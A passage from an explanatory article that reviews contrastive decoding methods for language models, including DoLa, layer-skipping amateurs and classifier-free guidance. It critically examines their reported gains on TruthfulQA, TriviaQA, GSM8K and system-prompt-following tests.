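| GSM8K | 10.8 → 10.5 | 16.7 → 18.0 | 33.8 → 35.5 | 51.2 → 54.0 |

MC1 and MC2 are two ways of scoring the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. FACTOR gives the model a passage and four continuations, only one of which is factually correct. StrategyQA asks questions that require combining several facts. Gains on FACTOR, StrategyQA and GSM8K are mostly between one and four points, far smaller than the gains on MC2.

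DoLa corrected some popular mistakes when the 33-billion-parameter model wrote its own answers to TruthfulQA. For a question about when the Declaration of Independence was signed, ordinary decoding produced July 4, 1776, while DoLa produced the correct date, August 2. For a question about the effects of red shoes, ordinary decoding produced "I have no comment", while DoLa produced the answer that red shoes make it harder to hide. The test counts "I have no comment" as true but uninformative, so a method can raise the combined score just by making the model refuse less often.

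DoLa cut this model's refusals from 38% to 8% and lowered the share of truthful answers from 62.5% to 56.4%, but the combined score rose by 17 points. Fewer refusals explain much of that improvement, but not all of it. Among answers rated informative, the truthful share rose from about 46% to 53% for this model and from 41% to 52% for the 65-billion-parameter model. These are real gains on this test, although the comparison is imperfect because the model answers more questions under DoLa.

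Chuang and colleagues report that DoLa beats contrastive decoding on GSM8K, but their comparison puts contrastive decoding at a disadvantage. Their usual amateur was the fully trained LLaMA-7B, which O'Brien and Lewis also found harmful. Chuang and colleagues tried smaller amateurs too, but ranked tokens only by the ratio of expert to amateur probabilities. O'Brien and Lewis used a milder contrast with the same experts and almost the same baseline scores, and it beat DoLa by about three to eight points at every model size.

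### Why one TruthfulQA score jumps and another barely moves

For the 13-billion-parameter model, MC2 rises by more than 21 points and MC1 by 0.6, which is about five of the test's 817 questions. Both scores use the probabilities that the model gives to answers written in advance. *No One Size Fits All* (2026) describes MC1 as the share of questions on which the single true option has the highest log-probability. MC2 allows several true answers and measures their share of the total probability:

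MC2 = (sum of e^s over the true answers) / (sum of e^s over all answers)

Here s is an answer's score, normally its log-probability. The two measures can move independently, as in this made-up question with two true answers:

| Answer | Ordinary score | Score after contrast |
|---|---|---|
| A (true, used for MC1) | −10 | 2 |
| B (true) | −10.5 | 12 |
| C (false) | −9.5 | 5 |

C scores higher than A both before and after the contrast, so MC1 is zero both times. But MC2 rises from 49% to 99.9%, because B now scores seven points higher than C on a logarithmic scale.

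DoLa's scores spread out in this way. Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai (2026), in *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models*, applied it to the 33-billion-parameter LLaMA and found a standard deviation of 31.3 among the scores of the true answers. A gap of 10 between two scores becomes a factor of 22,000 when they are exponentiated, so one answer often takes almost the entire total. MC2 then roughly counts the questions on which any true answer comes first, while MC1 still depends on one particular answer.

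Chuang and colleagues' scoring method is also a problem. They left out the final softmax for multiple-choice TruthfulQA, and for no other test, because the results were better without it. An appendix shows that, for the 7-billion-parameter model, MC2 rises from 40.6 to 52.2 with the softmax and to 63.8 without it, so half of the reported gain comes from this choice. MC1 is almost the same either way, at 31.9 with the softmax and 32.2 without it.

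Omitting the softmax matters because the scores are no longer log-probabilities. Log-probabilities are never above zero, so adding a token to an answer can't raise its total score. Without the softmax, a token that is more probable at the last layer than at the early one gets a positive score, and an answer can score higher because it is longer. If true and false answers in the test tend to differ in length, MC2 can change even if the model is no better at telling them apart.

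Later papers report different baseline scores for DoLa. *Mitigating Large Language Model Hallucination with Faithful Finetuning* (2024) lists its MC2 for LLaMA-7B as 52.21, while Das, Jin and colleagues (2024) list it as 63.8 in *Entropy Guided Extrapolative Decoding to Improve Factuality in Large Language Models*. Whether a new method beats DoLa can therefore depend on which score it is compared with.

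The most direct criticism is in *Steering off Course* (2025), which recalculated the metrics using what it describes as the correct method and tested more model families. Most gains outside the original LLaMA and Pythia models were not statistically significant, and some scores for Qwen 2 7B and Llama 2 70B fell slightly. *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa*, a post on the Alignment Forum, recommends a version of TruthfulQA with only two options per question, so that a model can't find the answer by picking the odd one out.

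### Nearly flat predictions in Llama 3

Early exit gives a useful amateur only if the output head can turn the early layer's state into a meaningful prediction. *PruneCD* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 1,000 TriviaQA questions. It measured the entropy of each prediction, which is low when a few tokens have most of the probability and high when the probability is spread widely. It also counted how many of the last layer's 25 most likely tokens were also in the other prediction's top 25.

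| Prediction | Entropy | Equivalent number of equally likely tokens | Shared top-25 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1.37 | 4 | 25 |
| Early exit, as DoLa uses it | 11.75 | 127,000 | 0.43 |
| Model with some layers skipped | 2.27 | 10 | 15.50 |

Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so the measured early-exit predictions are almost as flat as possible. If they were completely flat, subtracting them would not change the ranking of tokens, and DoLa's only effects would come from the mask and the repetition penalty.

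The search for the most divergent layer also turned out to be mostly unnecessary. Yu and colleagues found that it consistently chose the lowest layer available, which was layer 16 when it searched the upper half of the network and layer 0 when it searched the lower half. Sakai and colleagues saw much the same on the original LLaMA-7B, where DoLa chose layer 16 for TruthfulQA more than 80% of the time. Predictions tend to get closer to the final one at higher layers, so the lowest layer in a range is usually the most different.

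### Skipping layers instead of stopping early

Yu and colleagues build a better amateur by skipping only a few layers. The last layers still run, so the output head receives a vector in a form it can decode. The researchers suggest that upper layers amplify preferences formed earlier in the network, a step that early exit skips.

To decide which layers to skip, they first narrow the search to the half of the layers that matter least for predicting ordinary text, reasoning that changing "1911" to "1916" makes a sentence false but leaves it just as fluent. They then remove these layers one at a time and measure how far MC1 falls on validation questions from TruthfulQA. They skip the layers whose removal lowers MC1 the most, between three and eight of the 32 in the 8-billion-parameter model.

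The full model is the expert, and each token's score is log p_e − λ log p_a. This is O'Brien and Lewis's rule divided by 1 + β, with λ = β / (1 + β). For most tests, λ is between 0.1 and 0.3, which is a mild contrast (0.2 corresponds to a β of 0.25). For TruthfulQA, λ is between 1 and 1.5. When λ is 1, the score is the log of the ratio p_e / p_a, and when λ is above 1, the amateur's log-probability has more weight than the expert's.

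These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Test | Greedy decoding | DoLa | Skipped layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, truthful | 88.86% | 79.11% | 92.78% |
| TruthfulQA, informative | 42.03% | 66.46% | 85.19% |
| TruthfulQA, MC1 | 38.61 | 38.73 | 42.78 |
| TruthfulQA, MC2 | 58.63 | 56.66 | 61.65 |
| TriviaQA | 67.00% | 67.29% | 67.49% |
| Natural Questions | 36.98% | 37.34% | 37.62% |
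| StrategyQA | 75.41% | 73.41% | 76.55% |
| GSM8K | 77.18% | 78.17% | 81.43% |

DoLa's gain on TriviaQA was about 33 questions out of 11,313. A second measure, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, fell from 66.27 to 65.42. DoLa made the model's written answers to TruthfulQA less truthful and more informative, as it had with the 33-billion-parameter LLaMA. The repetition penalty may partly explain this, because the prompt tells the model to reply "I have no comment" when it is uncertain, and penalising words that have already appeared makes that reply less likely.

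Skipping layers does better than DoLa on every test in the table. The largest gains by far are on written answers to TruthfulQA, but Yu and colleagues say the method often makes the model answer "I have no comment" and then give a reason. The automatic judges count these answers as both truthful and informative. For example, when asked which subject all Asians are best at, the model declined to comment and added that no credible evidence supports the premise. That is a better answer than a bare refusal, but it doesn't show that the model has recovered a forgotten fact. The search for layers also used TruthfulQA, so the method is likely to do especially well there.

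TriviaQA and Natural Questions (a set of questions from Google searches) are better tests of recall. Skipping layers raised the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy by about half a point on each. On TriviaQA, the gain was 1.1 points for a 3-billion-parameter Llama and 0.8 for a 1-billion-parameter one. The gains on GSM8K, which tests arithmetic reasoning, were several times as large, between 3.2 and 4.6 points. O'Brien and Lewis found a similar pattern when they used a separate small model for the contrast, which improved reasoning but slightly lowered recall.

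The pattern held outside the Llama family. On Mistral-7B, skipping layers raised the TriviaQA score by one point and the GSM8K score by 2.6, while DoLa lowered both slightly and cut the StrategyQA score from 73.7% to 71.0%. But on TruthfulQA, skipping layers lowered Mistral's MC2 score by almost five points and the smallest Llama's share of truthful answers from 73.4% to 66.5%.

Tuning settings separately for each test could make any of these methods look better than it is. When Yu and colleagues fixed one choice of layers per model and set λ to 0.2 for every test, skipping layers still matched or beat greedy decoding on all the other tests, although the gain on StrategyQA for the 8-billion-parameter model shrank to 0.2 points. DoLa with fixed settings lowered several scores. Running the expert and the amateur side by side slows generation slightly, from 35.8 to 33.7 tokens per second, compared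 with 30.8 for DoLa.

### Does it matter which early layer one subtracts?

If late layers add facts, the choice of early layer should matter a lot. The evidence from the original LLaMA models is mixed. Chuang and colleagues tried subtracting just layer 0, whose prediction depends only on the most recent token. On multiple-choice TruthfulQA, the 7-billion-parameter model still reached an MC2 of 61.7, compared with 63.8 for full DoLa, and an MC1 of 31.6, compared with 32.2. Subtracting a prediction made without the question therefore gives most of DoLa's gain on this test.

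A fixed layer chosen on validation data did even better on this test. For the 7-billion-parameter model, that was layer 30, two layers from the end, with an MC2 of 68.3. Fixed layers were also slightly better than DoLa's changing choice in most of the FACTOR comparisons, though usually worse on StrategyQA and GSM8K. Picking layers at random lowered FACTOR scores substantially, from 62.6% to 54.8% for the 13-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia passages. So the choice of layer can matter, but choosing a new layer for every token doesn't seem to be the important part.

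Das and colleagues choose the early layer by its own entropy and extend the last layer's prediction as if the network had more layers. If a token's probability has risen or fallen steadily through the final layers, they fit a straight line to it and continue that line past the last layer. This resembles Chang and colleagues' extrapolation to larger models, but uses depth instead of model size. The method raised the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA's MC1 to 36.1 and its FACTOR score to 63.1%, about one point above DoLa. For the 33-billion-parameter model, MC1 fell from 31.7 to 29.9.

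Extending the prediction without subtracting anything raised MC1 by only 1.2 points, so most of the improvement came from the contrast. But when Das and colleagues chose the early layer at random instead of by their rule, MC2 was 56.7, compared with 40.6 for ordinary decoding and 63.7 for their full method, so about 70% of the gain in MC2 remained.

Sakai and colleagues choose the layer from the network's attention, the weights that determine how much each position draws on earlier tokens. One of their rules picks the layer whose attention differs most from the last layer's. The other two pick the layer that spreads its attention most widely or concentrates it most narrowly. On LLaMA-7B, choosing the most concentrated layer raised MC2 to 62.8, compared with 56.5 for DoLa in their tests, and its choices varied between layers 22 and 30. Among newer models the differences almost vanish:

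| Model | Ordinary MC2 | DoLa | Most different attention | Widest attention | Narrowest attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 40.4 | 56.5 | 56.2 | 55.4 | 62.8 |
| LLaMA-65B | 46.5 | 58.7 | 59.0 | 59.7 | 59.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 48.0 | 56.3 | 56.4 | 56.3 | 56.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.1 | 57.4 | 57.5 | 57.4 | 57.4 |

For Mistral, one of these rules selected layers from the upper half of the network and the others from the lower half, yet the results are practically identical. This is hard to explain if the contrast picks out facts that appear at a particular depth.

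Nearly flat predictions offer an explanation. Suppose that an early layer gives each of V tokens the same probability, 1/V. If one leaves out the softmax, as Chuang and colleagues did on this test, an answer of n tokens scores:

log P(answer) + n × log V

For Llama 3, log V is about 11.8. Each extra token adds that much to the score, and the log-probability of most tokens in a sensible answer subtracts less than that, so longer answers rank higher almost regardless of their content. The mask can also change the ranking by penalising answers that contain unlikely tokens, but that penalty doesn't depend on the early layer either, so any such layer would give the same result.

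Sakai and colleagues say that they follow DoLa's evaluation protocol, and their results look much as this explanation predicts. With DoLa, nine of their ten models have an MC2 between 55.5 and 59.0, although the models range from 2.7 to 65 billion parameters and their ordinary scores from 40.4 to 49.1. The tenth, Gemma-2-2B, has a printed score of 3.0, which is probably a misprint. On MC1, a 3-billion-parameter Llama overtakes the 65-billion-parameter one, by 34.3 to 33.3. If the method brings out what each model knows, models that differ so much in knowledge should not converge on similar scores. Ranking the answers by length alone would be an easy test of this explanation.

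FACTOR keeps the softmax, so when the early layer's prediction is flat, only the mask can change an answer's score. All four rules raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on Wikipedia passages from 63.9% to between 67.1% and 67.4%. On news, DoLa gained 0.3 points and the attention rules lost about one point. A run with the mask but no contrast, like the one by O'Brien and Lewis, would show whether the early layer contributes anything. Every rule lowered Gemma-2-2B's accuracy, with DoLa reducing it on news from 67.7% to 46.5%.

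### Where in the network do facts appear?

In a doctoral thesis, DoLa's first author, Chuang, presents the method as a remedy for models that fail to use knowledge stored in their weights. The Soyinka example and the measurements on names fit this view, since they show predictions of factual words changing in late layers. But the model may have retrieved the fact before its prediction changed. Training fits the output head to vectors from the last layer, so early exit will miss "Olympia" if a middle layer encodes it in another form. A probe trained on that layer might still find it.

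Evidence from newer models makes this distinction more important. In *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) compared early-exit predictions with final ones in models released from 2023 onwards. In Llama-2-7B, the two gradually become similar. In Llama-3-8B and the Qwen models, they remain very different through most of the network and become similar only near the end. Instruction tuning delayed this further in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

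Wei and colleagues also calculated how much computation early exit could save. They let the model stop whenever its current prediction was close enough to the final one, which a real system couldn't know in advance. If accuracy was allowed to drop by up to about 5%, Llama-2-7B could skip 4.7% of its layers on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while Llama-3-8B could skip 0.2%. The trend has exceptions, including OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, which could skip 7.3%.

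The late agreement in newer models fits DoLa's theory, in that the final answer becomes visible only at the end. But Wei and colleagues found it in mathematics and programming as well as in factual questions, and it depended much more on the model than on the task. It therefore looks like a general feature of how these networks compute their output.

The layer-skipping experiments suggest that some of the relevant processing happens in earlier layers. In one example, Yu and colleagues skipped layers 6, 7, 9 and 12 of the 8-billion-parameter Llama, all in the lower half of the network. This does not prove that those four layers store facts, because removing an early layer also disturbs every layer above it. But it shows that a model's truthfulness depends heavily on layers that DoLa's theory associates with grammar and surface patterns.

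Das and colleagues tracked LLaMA-7B's predictions through its layers on 100 questions from TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. The entropy of the predictions kept changing through the last layers on TruthfulQA but changed slowly on the other two tests, which suggests that the model had reached its answer earlier. If so, contrasting the last layers with the middle ones should help least with plain recall, where Yu and colleagues found almost no gain.

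*Steering off Course* also rejects the idea that a model's factual knowledge develops gradually from layer to layer. It traces token probabilities through several models and argues that DoLa fails outside a few model families because the earlier layers don't provide a meaningful signal.

Chuang and colleagues found that DoLa can make a small model less accurate. It lowered GPT-2 Medium's accuracy on FACTOR's news passages from 41.0% to 22.2%, below the 25% expected from guessing. They suggest that a model with 335 million parameters knows too few facts for its layers to differ in a useful way. They also describe an earlier method, autocontrastive decoding, that trains separate output heads for the early layers of small GPT-2 models. It made the text more varied and coherent but increased the number of false claims, so training an output head for an early layer is not enough to make the contrast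 improve factual accuracy.

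## Does giving the prompt more weight bring out better answers?

Classifier-free guidance uses the full model without its prompt as the amateur. The method comes from image generation, where it is a standard way to make pictures match their captions.

### From images to text

A diffusion model creates an image by starting with random noise and removing a little of it at each step. To get a picture of a dog, researchers first used classifier guidance, in which a separate network estimates how likely the unfinished image is to show a dog, and each step adjusts the image to raise that estimate. In 2022, Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans of Google removed the need for a separate network. They sometimes trained their diffusion model without captions, so it learned to predict with or without one, and they used the difference between the two predictions in place of the classifier.

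*Generative Models* (2026), a textbook, lists DALL-E 2, Imagen and Stable Diffusion among the systems that adopted classifier-free guidance. It attributes the better results to the fact that a classifier can recognise a dog from a few features and ignore the rest of the picture, whereas the diffusion model's own prediction has to account for the whole image. Strong guidance also makes the images less varied.

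Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, applied the idea to ordinary language models. Call the prompt c and a possible continuation w. The aim is to favour continuations from which one could guess the prompt:

P_γ(w | c) ∝ P(w) × P(c | w)^γ

Gamma (γ) is the guidance strength, and P(c | w) does the work of the classifier. Bayes' rule expresses it in terms that a language model can compute:

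P(c | w) = P(w | c) × P(c) / P(w)

The prompt's own probability, P(c), is the same for every continuation, so it disappears when the values are divided by their total. This leaves:

P_γ(w | c) ∝ P(w | c)^γ / P(w)^(γ − 1)

Taking logarithms gives the rule for choosing a token:

score = unprompted logit + γ × (prompted logit − unprompted logit)

*Simple Guidance Mechanisms for Discrete Diffusion Models* (Schiff, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) derives the same rule for diffusion models that work with tokens instead of pixels, and normalises the result separately at each position. An ordinary language model also normalises at every token, which only approximates the target distribution over whole continuations.

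Setting γ to 0 removes the prompt's influence, setting it to 1 gives ordinary decoding, and higher values exaggerate the prompt's effect. The guided logit equals γ × prompted logit − (γ − 1) × unprompted logit. This is the contrast rule with the prompted prediction as the expert, the unprompted one as the amateur, and β = γ − 1, so the usual γ of 1.5 matches O'Brien and Lewis's usual β of 0.5.

Unlike an image model, a language model needs no special training for this, because it can continue a text from any starting point. For their standard benchmarks, Sanchez and colleagues gave the unprompted prediction only the last token of the prompt. (Li, Holtzman and colleagues had done the same to weaken their small amateur model.) The second prediction nearly doubles the computation per token, but the method doesn't require keeping a second model in memory.

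Take "The capital of Australia is" with the logits used before, and suppose that adding the line "From a geography textbook:" in front of it raises Canberra's logit from 1 to 1.7. The added line is the prompt that guidance strengthens, and the rest of the text is kept for both predictions.

| Token | Logit without the line | Logit with it | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
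| Sydney | 2 | 2 | 53% | 46% | 38% | 24% |
| Canberra | 1 | 1.7 | 39% | 48% | 57% | 73% |
| Melbourne | 0 | 0 | 7% | 6% | 5% | 3% |

With the line but no guidance, greedy decoding still picks Sydney. At γ = 1.5, Canberra's score is 1 + 1.5 × 0.7 = 2.05, just above Sydney's 2.

### What guidance strengthens

Guidance exaggerates whatever shift in the mixture's weights the prompt causes, whether or not that shift favors the truth. If the added line had named a joke forum and lowered Canberra's logit to 0.5, Canberra would have a probability of 16% under ordinary decoding and 11% at γ = 2. Guidance helps when the prompt resembles careful writing, but a question full of spelling mistakes could get a worse answer with guidance than without it.

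Most questions carry little information about quality. For these, P(c | w) mainly measures how strongly an answer suggests that the question was asked. "Sydney" and "Canberra" both suggest a question about Australia. Guidance would favour "Canberra" regardless of whether it is correct, because it is rarer in ordinary text and so is stronger evidence that someone asked about the capital.

The same preference can replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Suppose that without the prompt, the right name is 100 times as probable as a wrong one because it is a common name. At γ = 1.5, the denominator favors the wrong name by a factor of 10, the square root of 100. The right name stays ahead only if the prompted model makes it at least 4.6 times as probable as the wrong one, since 4.6 to the power of 1.5 is about 10.

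Sanchez and colleagues illustrate how guidance keeps a story on its subject, using one that begins with a dragon flying over Paris. At each step they ranked the vocabulary by how much guidance raised or lowered each token. Words about dragons, cathedrals and skylines came near the top, while "Queensland", "1913" and "hostages" came near the bottom.

Guidance concentrates probability on fewer tokens. In an untuned 7-billion-parameter Falcon model, it lowered the average entropy of predictions from 5.4 to 4.7 across about 33,000 examples from a collection of instruction tasks. It also reorders the leading tokens to some extent, which lowering the temperature can't do.

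Sanchez and colleagues expected guidance to imitate instruction tuning, since both should make a model attend more closely to its prompt. Guidance did lower entropy to about the level of the instruction-tuned Falcon, but the two methods largely favoured different tokens. They conclude that their hypothesis was wrong and that guidance might complement instruction tuning.

### Context helps more than recall

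The main experiment compared γ = 1 with γ = 1.5 on GPT-2, Pythia and LLaMA models, using nine standard tests. These are the LLaMA results, with ordinary decoding first in each cell:

| Test | 7B | 13B | 30B | 65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 73.6 → 81.3 | 76.2 → 82.2 | 77.5 → 83.9 | 79.1 → 84.0 |
| SciQ | 66.3 → 75.4 | 91.1 → 95.1 | 94.3 → 96.4 | 95.1 → 96.6 |
| ARC, easy | 52.5 → 58.9 | 74.8 → 79.1 | 78.9 → 83.2 | 79.7 → 84.2 |
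| ARC, challenge | 41.5 → 43.9 | 47.8 → 54.2 | 52.9 → 57.4 | 55.6 → 59.0 |
| HellaSwag | 73.0 → 76.9 | 79.1 → 82.1 | 82.6 → 85.3 | 84.1 → 86.3 |
| PIQA | 77.4 → 79.8 | 80.1 → 80.9 | 82.3 → 82.3 | 82.3 → 82.6 |
| BoolQ | 73.1 → 71.8 | 78.0 → 75.8 | 82.7 → 80.0 | 84.8 → 83.0 |
| WinoGrande | 67.1 → 65.5 | 72.8 → 71.5 | 75.8 → 74.1 | 77.4 → 76.1 |
| TriviaQA | 56.0 → 52.7 | 62.4 → 59.8 | 69.7 → 67.9 | 73.3 → 71.8 |

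SciQ and ARC contain science questions, PIQA contains questions about everyday physical tasks, and BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions. WinoGrande tests whether a model can work out what a word such as "it" refers to.

The most impressive gain is on LAMBADA, where guidance put the smallest LLaMA ahead of the 77.9% that Google's PaLM had scored with 540 billion parameters. LAMBADA is unusually well suited to guidance because a reader can guess the last word of each passage only from the whole passage, while the unprompted prediction is made with almost none of it. Subtracting that prediction removes words that are merely common and leaves words that fit the story. The model gives more correct answers because it makes better use of the text in front of it, not because it recalls more.

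Another large gain, nine points on SciQ for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, may partly reflect a fault in the set-up. Without guidance, the model scored 66.3%, below the 72.1% scored by a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, so something seems to have been wrong with that baseline. The gains of 1.5 to 4 points for the larger models look more typical.

Most of these tests are multiple choice, and the evaluation software picks the option with the highest score. Guidance roughly discounts each option by how likely it would be without the question, so an option is no longer picked just because it is a common phrase. This can improve the choice between listed answers without making the model more likely to write the right answer on its own.

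Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, object to this kind of scoring altogether, because guided scores no longer represent what a model learned about the probability of a text. This would be a reason not to read the scores as levels of confidence. But picking the best of four options requires only a ranking, and accuracy measures whether that ranking is better.

Guidance lowered every LLaMA model's score on TriviaQA's recall questions by 1.5 to 3.3 points. Sanchez and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it contained the right name anywhere, so differences in format are unlikely to explain the loss. O'Brien and Lewis found a similar drop of 2.3 points when they subtracted a small model from the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA.

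On TriviaQA, guidance helped models that could answer hardly any of the questions and hurt those that could answer more. All four GPT-2 models and the two smallest Pythia models improved slightly. Pythia models with 1 and 1.4 billion parameters stayed level, at 12.3% and 15.9%, and the three larger ones lost about a point each. Perhaps weak models often give answers unrelated to the question, and guidance keeps them on the subject, whereas stronger models already stay on the subject and the preference for rare names makes their answers worse. Sorting the questions by how common the right answer is would test this.

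Sanchez and colleagues write that the improvement was consistent except on WinoGrande and the harder ARC set, and that the reasons for these exceptions are unknown. In their table, however, LLaMA's scores on BoolQ, WinoGrande and TriviaQA fell at every model size, while its scores on the harder ARC set rose at every size.

### Is guidance as good as a model twice the size?

Guidance nearly doubles the computation, so one could instead run a model twice as large. Sanchez and colleagues compared the two options by fitting curves of accuracy against computation for guided and unguided models. On five of the nine tests, the curves did not differ significantly. Guidance was significantly better on LAMBADA and SciQ, and the larger unguided models were better on WinoGrande and TriviaQA.

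They conclude from this that a guided model can generally perform as well as one twice its size. The evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests, because a test on only 15 models from three families can easily miss a real difference, especially with a strict significance threshold of 0.01. The guided curves also used the best guidance strength for each model, so each guided score is the best of several attempts. Matching the larger model would still be useful to someone whose hardware can't hold it, because guidance takes more time but hardly any more memory for weights.

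### Reasoning and code

Sanchez and colleagues tested guidance on chain-of-thought reasoning with two instruction-tuned models, WizardLM-30B and Guanaco-65B, using word problems from GSM8K and AQuA. A small amount of guidance raised both accuracy and the share of solutions that ended in a readable answer, so part of the accuracy gain came from finishing in the required format. With strong guidance, nearly all solutions still ended in a readable answer, but accuracy fell. In O'Brien and Lewis's experiments with a small amateur model, formatting accounted for almost none of the improvement.

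The programming results show how guidance affects rare solutions. They come from CodeGen, a model with 350 million parameters, sampled at a temperature of 0.2 on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python tasks.

| Guidance strength | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 | 11.0% | 17.0% | 22.0% |
| γ = 1.1 | 11.8% | 18.1% | 20.1% |
| γ = 1.25 | 11.4% | 17.3% | 18.9% |
| γ = 1.5 | 10.9% | 16.7% | 18.3% |
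| γ = 2 | 8.6% | 14.6% | 17.6% |

A little guidance makes the first attempt slightly more likely to succeed, but the model solves fewer tasks when given 100 attempts. Sanchez and colleagues found many tasks that the model occasionally solved without guidance and never solved with it. On these tasks, guidance hides abilities that repeated sampling would have revealed. The pattern is less regular at higher temperatures. At a temperature of 0.6, for example, γ = 1.1 raised the score for 100 attempts from 23.7% to 25.5%. The paper's results for larger CodeGen models are hard to use because the figures for the 2-billion and 6-billion-parameter versions are identical to the last decimal, which is almost certainly a copying error.

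Some of the newer evidence on correctness comes from diffusion language models, which start with a row of blanks and fill them in over many steps. Li, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Classifier-Free Guidance via Dynamic Low-Confidence Masking*, tested guidance on LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model of this kind. They also tried an adaptive version that gets the weaker prediction by blanking out the filled-in tokens the model is least confident about, instead of using a fixed, uninformative input.

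| Test | No guidance | Standard guidance | Adaptive guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 70.7 | 70.8 | 73.5 |
| GPQA | 26.1 | 29.4 | 33.3 |
| MMLU | 65.9 | 65.8 | 66.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 45.5 | 45.1 | 46.2 |
| Sudoku | 35.0 | 34.0 | 42.0 |
| Countdown | 15.3 | 14.2 | 15.8 |

Standard guidance made almost no difference except on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. The unguided model scored barely above the 25% expected from guessing among GPQA's four options. The adaptive version did better and helped most on problems that a model solves by building on its own partial work. It barely changed scores on MMLU, which tests broad knowledge.

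This contrast differs from the one Sanchez and colleagues proposed. Blanking out uncertain tokens makes the final prediction depend more on those tokens, so the gains don't come just from giving the question more weight. The gains were smaller for a second model, Dream-7B, which improved by one point on GSM8K and 0.2 points on GPQA, although its Sudoku score rose from 72% to 80%.

The timing of guidance also seems to matter in diffusion models. *Commitment Before Realization* (2026) examines when guidance becomes unnecessary, using tasks such as writing a sentence that contains given keywords. With three keywords and a guidance weight of 0.5, only 17 of 200 prompts still depended on guidance at the latest point tested. A heavier weight brought no clear benefit, as failures rose from 38 at a weight of 0.5 to 64 at a weight of 4. *Global Context Guidance for Diffusion Large Language Models*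 (2026) proposes avoiding the second prediction by steering the model's internal features in a single pass.

### Following instructions

Guidance has a more obvious use in chatbots. A developer usually sets a chatbot's behaviour with a system prompt, a block of instructions placed before the conversation, and models often neglect it. Sanchez and colleagues strengthened it with a negative prompt, which replaces the empty prompt in the prediction to be subtracted:

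score = negative-prompt logit + γ × (prompted logit − negative-prompt logit)

The negative prompt was the chatbot's default instruction to write an appropriate response. The real prompt was the same instruction with a change, such as a request for a sad response. Because the two prompts are otherwise identical, subtracting the model's predictions under the negative prompt from its predictions under the real one isolates the effect of that change.

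A test of guidance on GPT4All, a small chatbot, used 25 system prompts and 46 user requests. In 611 votes, 71 volunteers compared guided and ordinary responses without knowing which was which. At a guidance strength of γ = 3, they judged that the guided response followed the system prompt better 75% of the time. They preferred it for relevance to the user's request 52% of the time, close to a tie, and relevance got worse from γ = 4 upwards. The 75% is the best result from six strengths, γ = 1 to 6, and may rest on only about 100 votes.

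The volunteers compared how well the responses followed an instruction about style, but the paper's abstract describes the result as a 75% preference for the guided chatbot, which sounds like a judgement of overall quality. In one example, the system prompt asks for enthusiasm and the user asks about the Cambridge Analytica scandal. The ordinary response is a sober summary. The guided one, at γ = 5, begins "Oh my goodness!" and describes the company's methods as "essentially hacking people's brains". It follows the instruction much better but describes the scandal less accurately.

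Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) studied system prompts more thoroughly, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In most of their tests, the negative prompt was the conversation without the system prompt. Adding the plausibility mask from contrastive decoding, with the usual α of 0.1, brought modest further gains.

Their distractor test contains 504 conversations in which an assistant with a particular job sees up to 20 examples of an unrelated task, such as translation, and must stick to its job. The unrelated examples appear in both predictions, so their influence partly cancels, while the influence of the system prompt remains. In another test, System-IFEval, the system prompt contains precise demands, such as that a résumé contain at least 12 placeholders in square brackets. The other tests include attempts to trick the model into breaking its rules. The table shows the percentage of cases passed, using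 the best guidance strength for each test. The last two columns are for the same model after Mu and colleagues trained it further to obey system prompts.

| Test | Original model | With guidance | Trained further | Trained further, with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distractors | 63.3 | 78.8 | 81.3 | 83.9 |
| System-IFEval | 66.6 | 77.2 | 84.0 | 85.1 |
| Handwritten cases | 51.9 | 57.7 | 66.5 | 68.2 |
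| TensorTrust | 55.4 | 61.0 | 77.8 | 79.7 |
| System-Rules | 62.3 | 64.0 | 85.3 | 86.6 |

The improvements on the first two tests are large and well outside the margin of error. Choosing the best strength for each test slightly overstates the benefit of guidance, but with γ = 1.5 on every test, the original model would still have scored 78.2% and 75.5% on these two. Mu and colleagues suggest that guidance amplifies some mechanism for following system prompts that the model already has. In that sense, guidance brings out something that ordinary sampling misses.

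After further training, however, the model without guidance beat the original model with guidance on every test. Adding guidance to the trained model produced gains too small to distinguish from chance. One would expect this if post-training and guidance strengthen the same tendency.

None of these tests checks whether a response is true. A résumé passes if it has enough placeholders, whatever they stand for, and an assistant passes a distractor test by staying in its role. Sometimes following the prompt means giving the user less help. In one handwritten case, the assistant is supposed to write only sales emails, so the correct response is to decline when a user asks for an email to Tim Cook about cancelling a subscription.

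Instruction tuning may be one reason guidance remains rare in chatbots. Sanchez and colleagues note that users of a tuned model who want happier text can simply ask for "very happy text". *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* (2026) describes guidance as not widely used when running large language models. The paper instead uses the difference between the two predictions during reinforcement learning, to decide how much credit each token deserves. *Projected Autoregression* (2026) applies guidance to an experimental model that predicts vectors before converting them into words. Guidance strengths between 1.5 and 3 worked best, and higher values made the text more coherent but less varied, as in image generation.

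### Prompts and tags that mark quality

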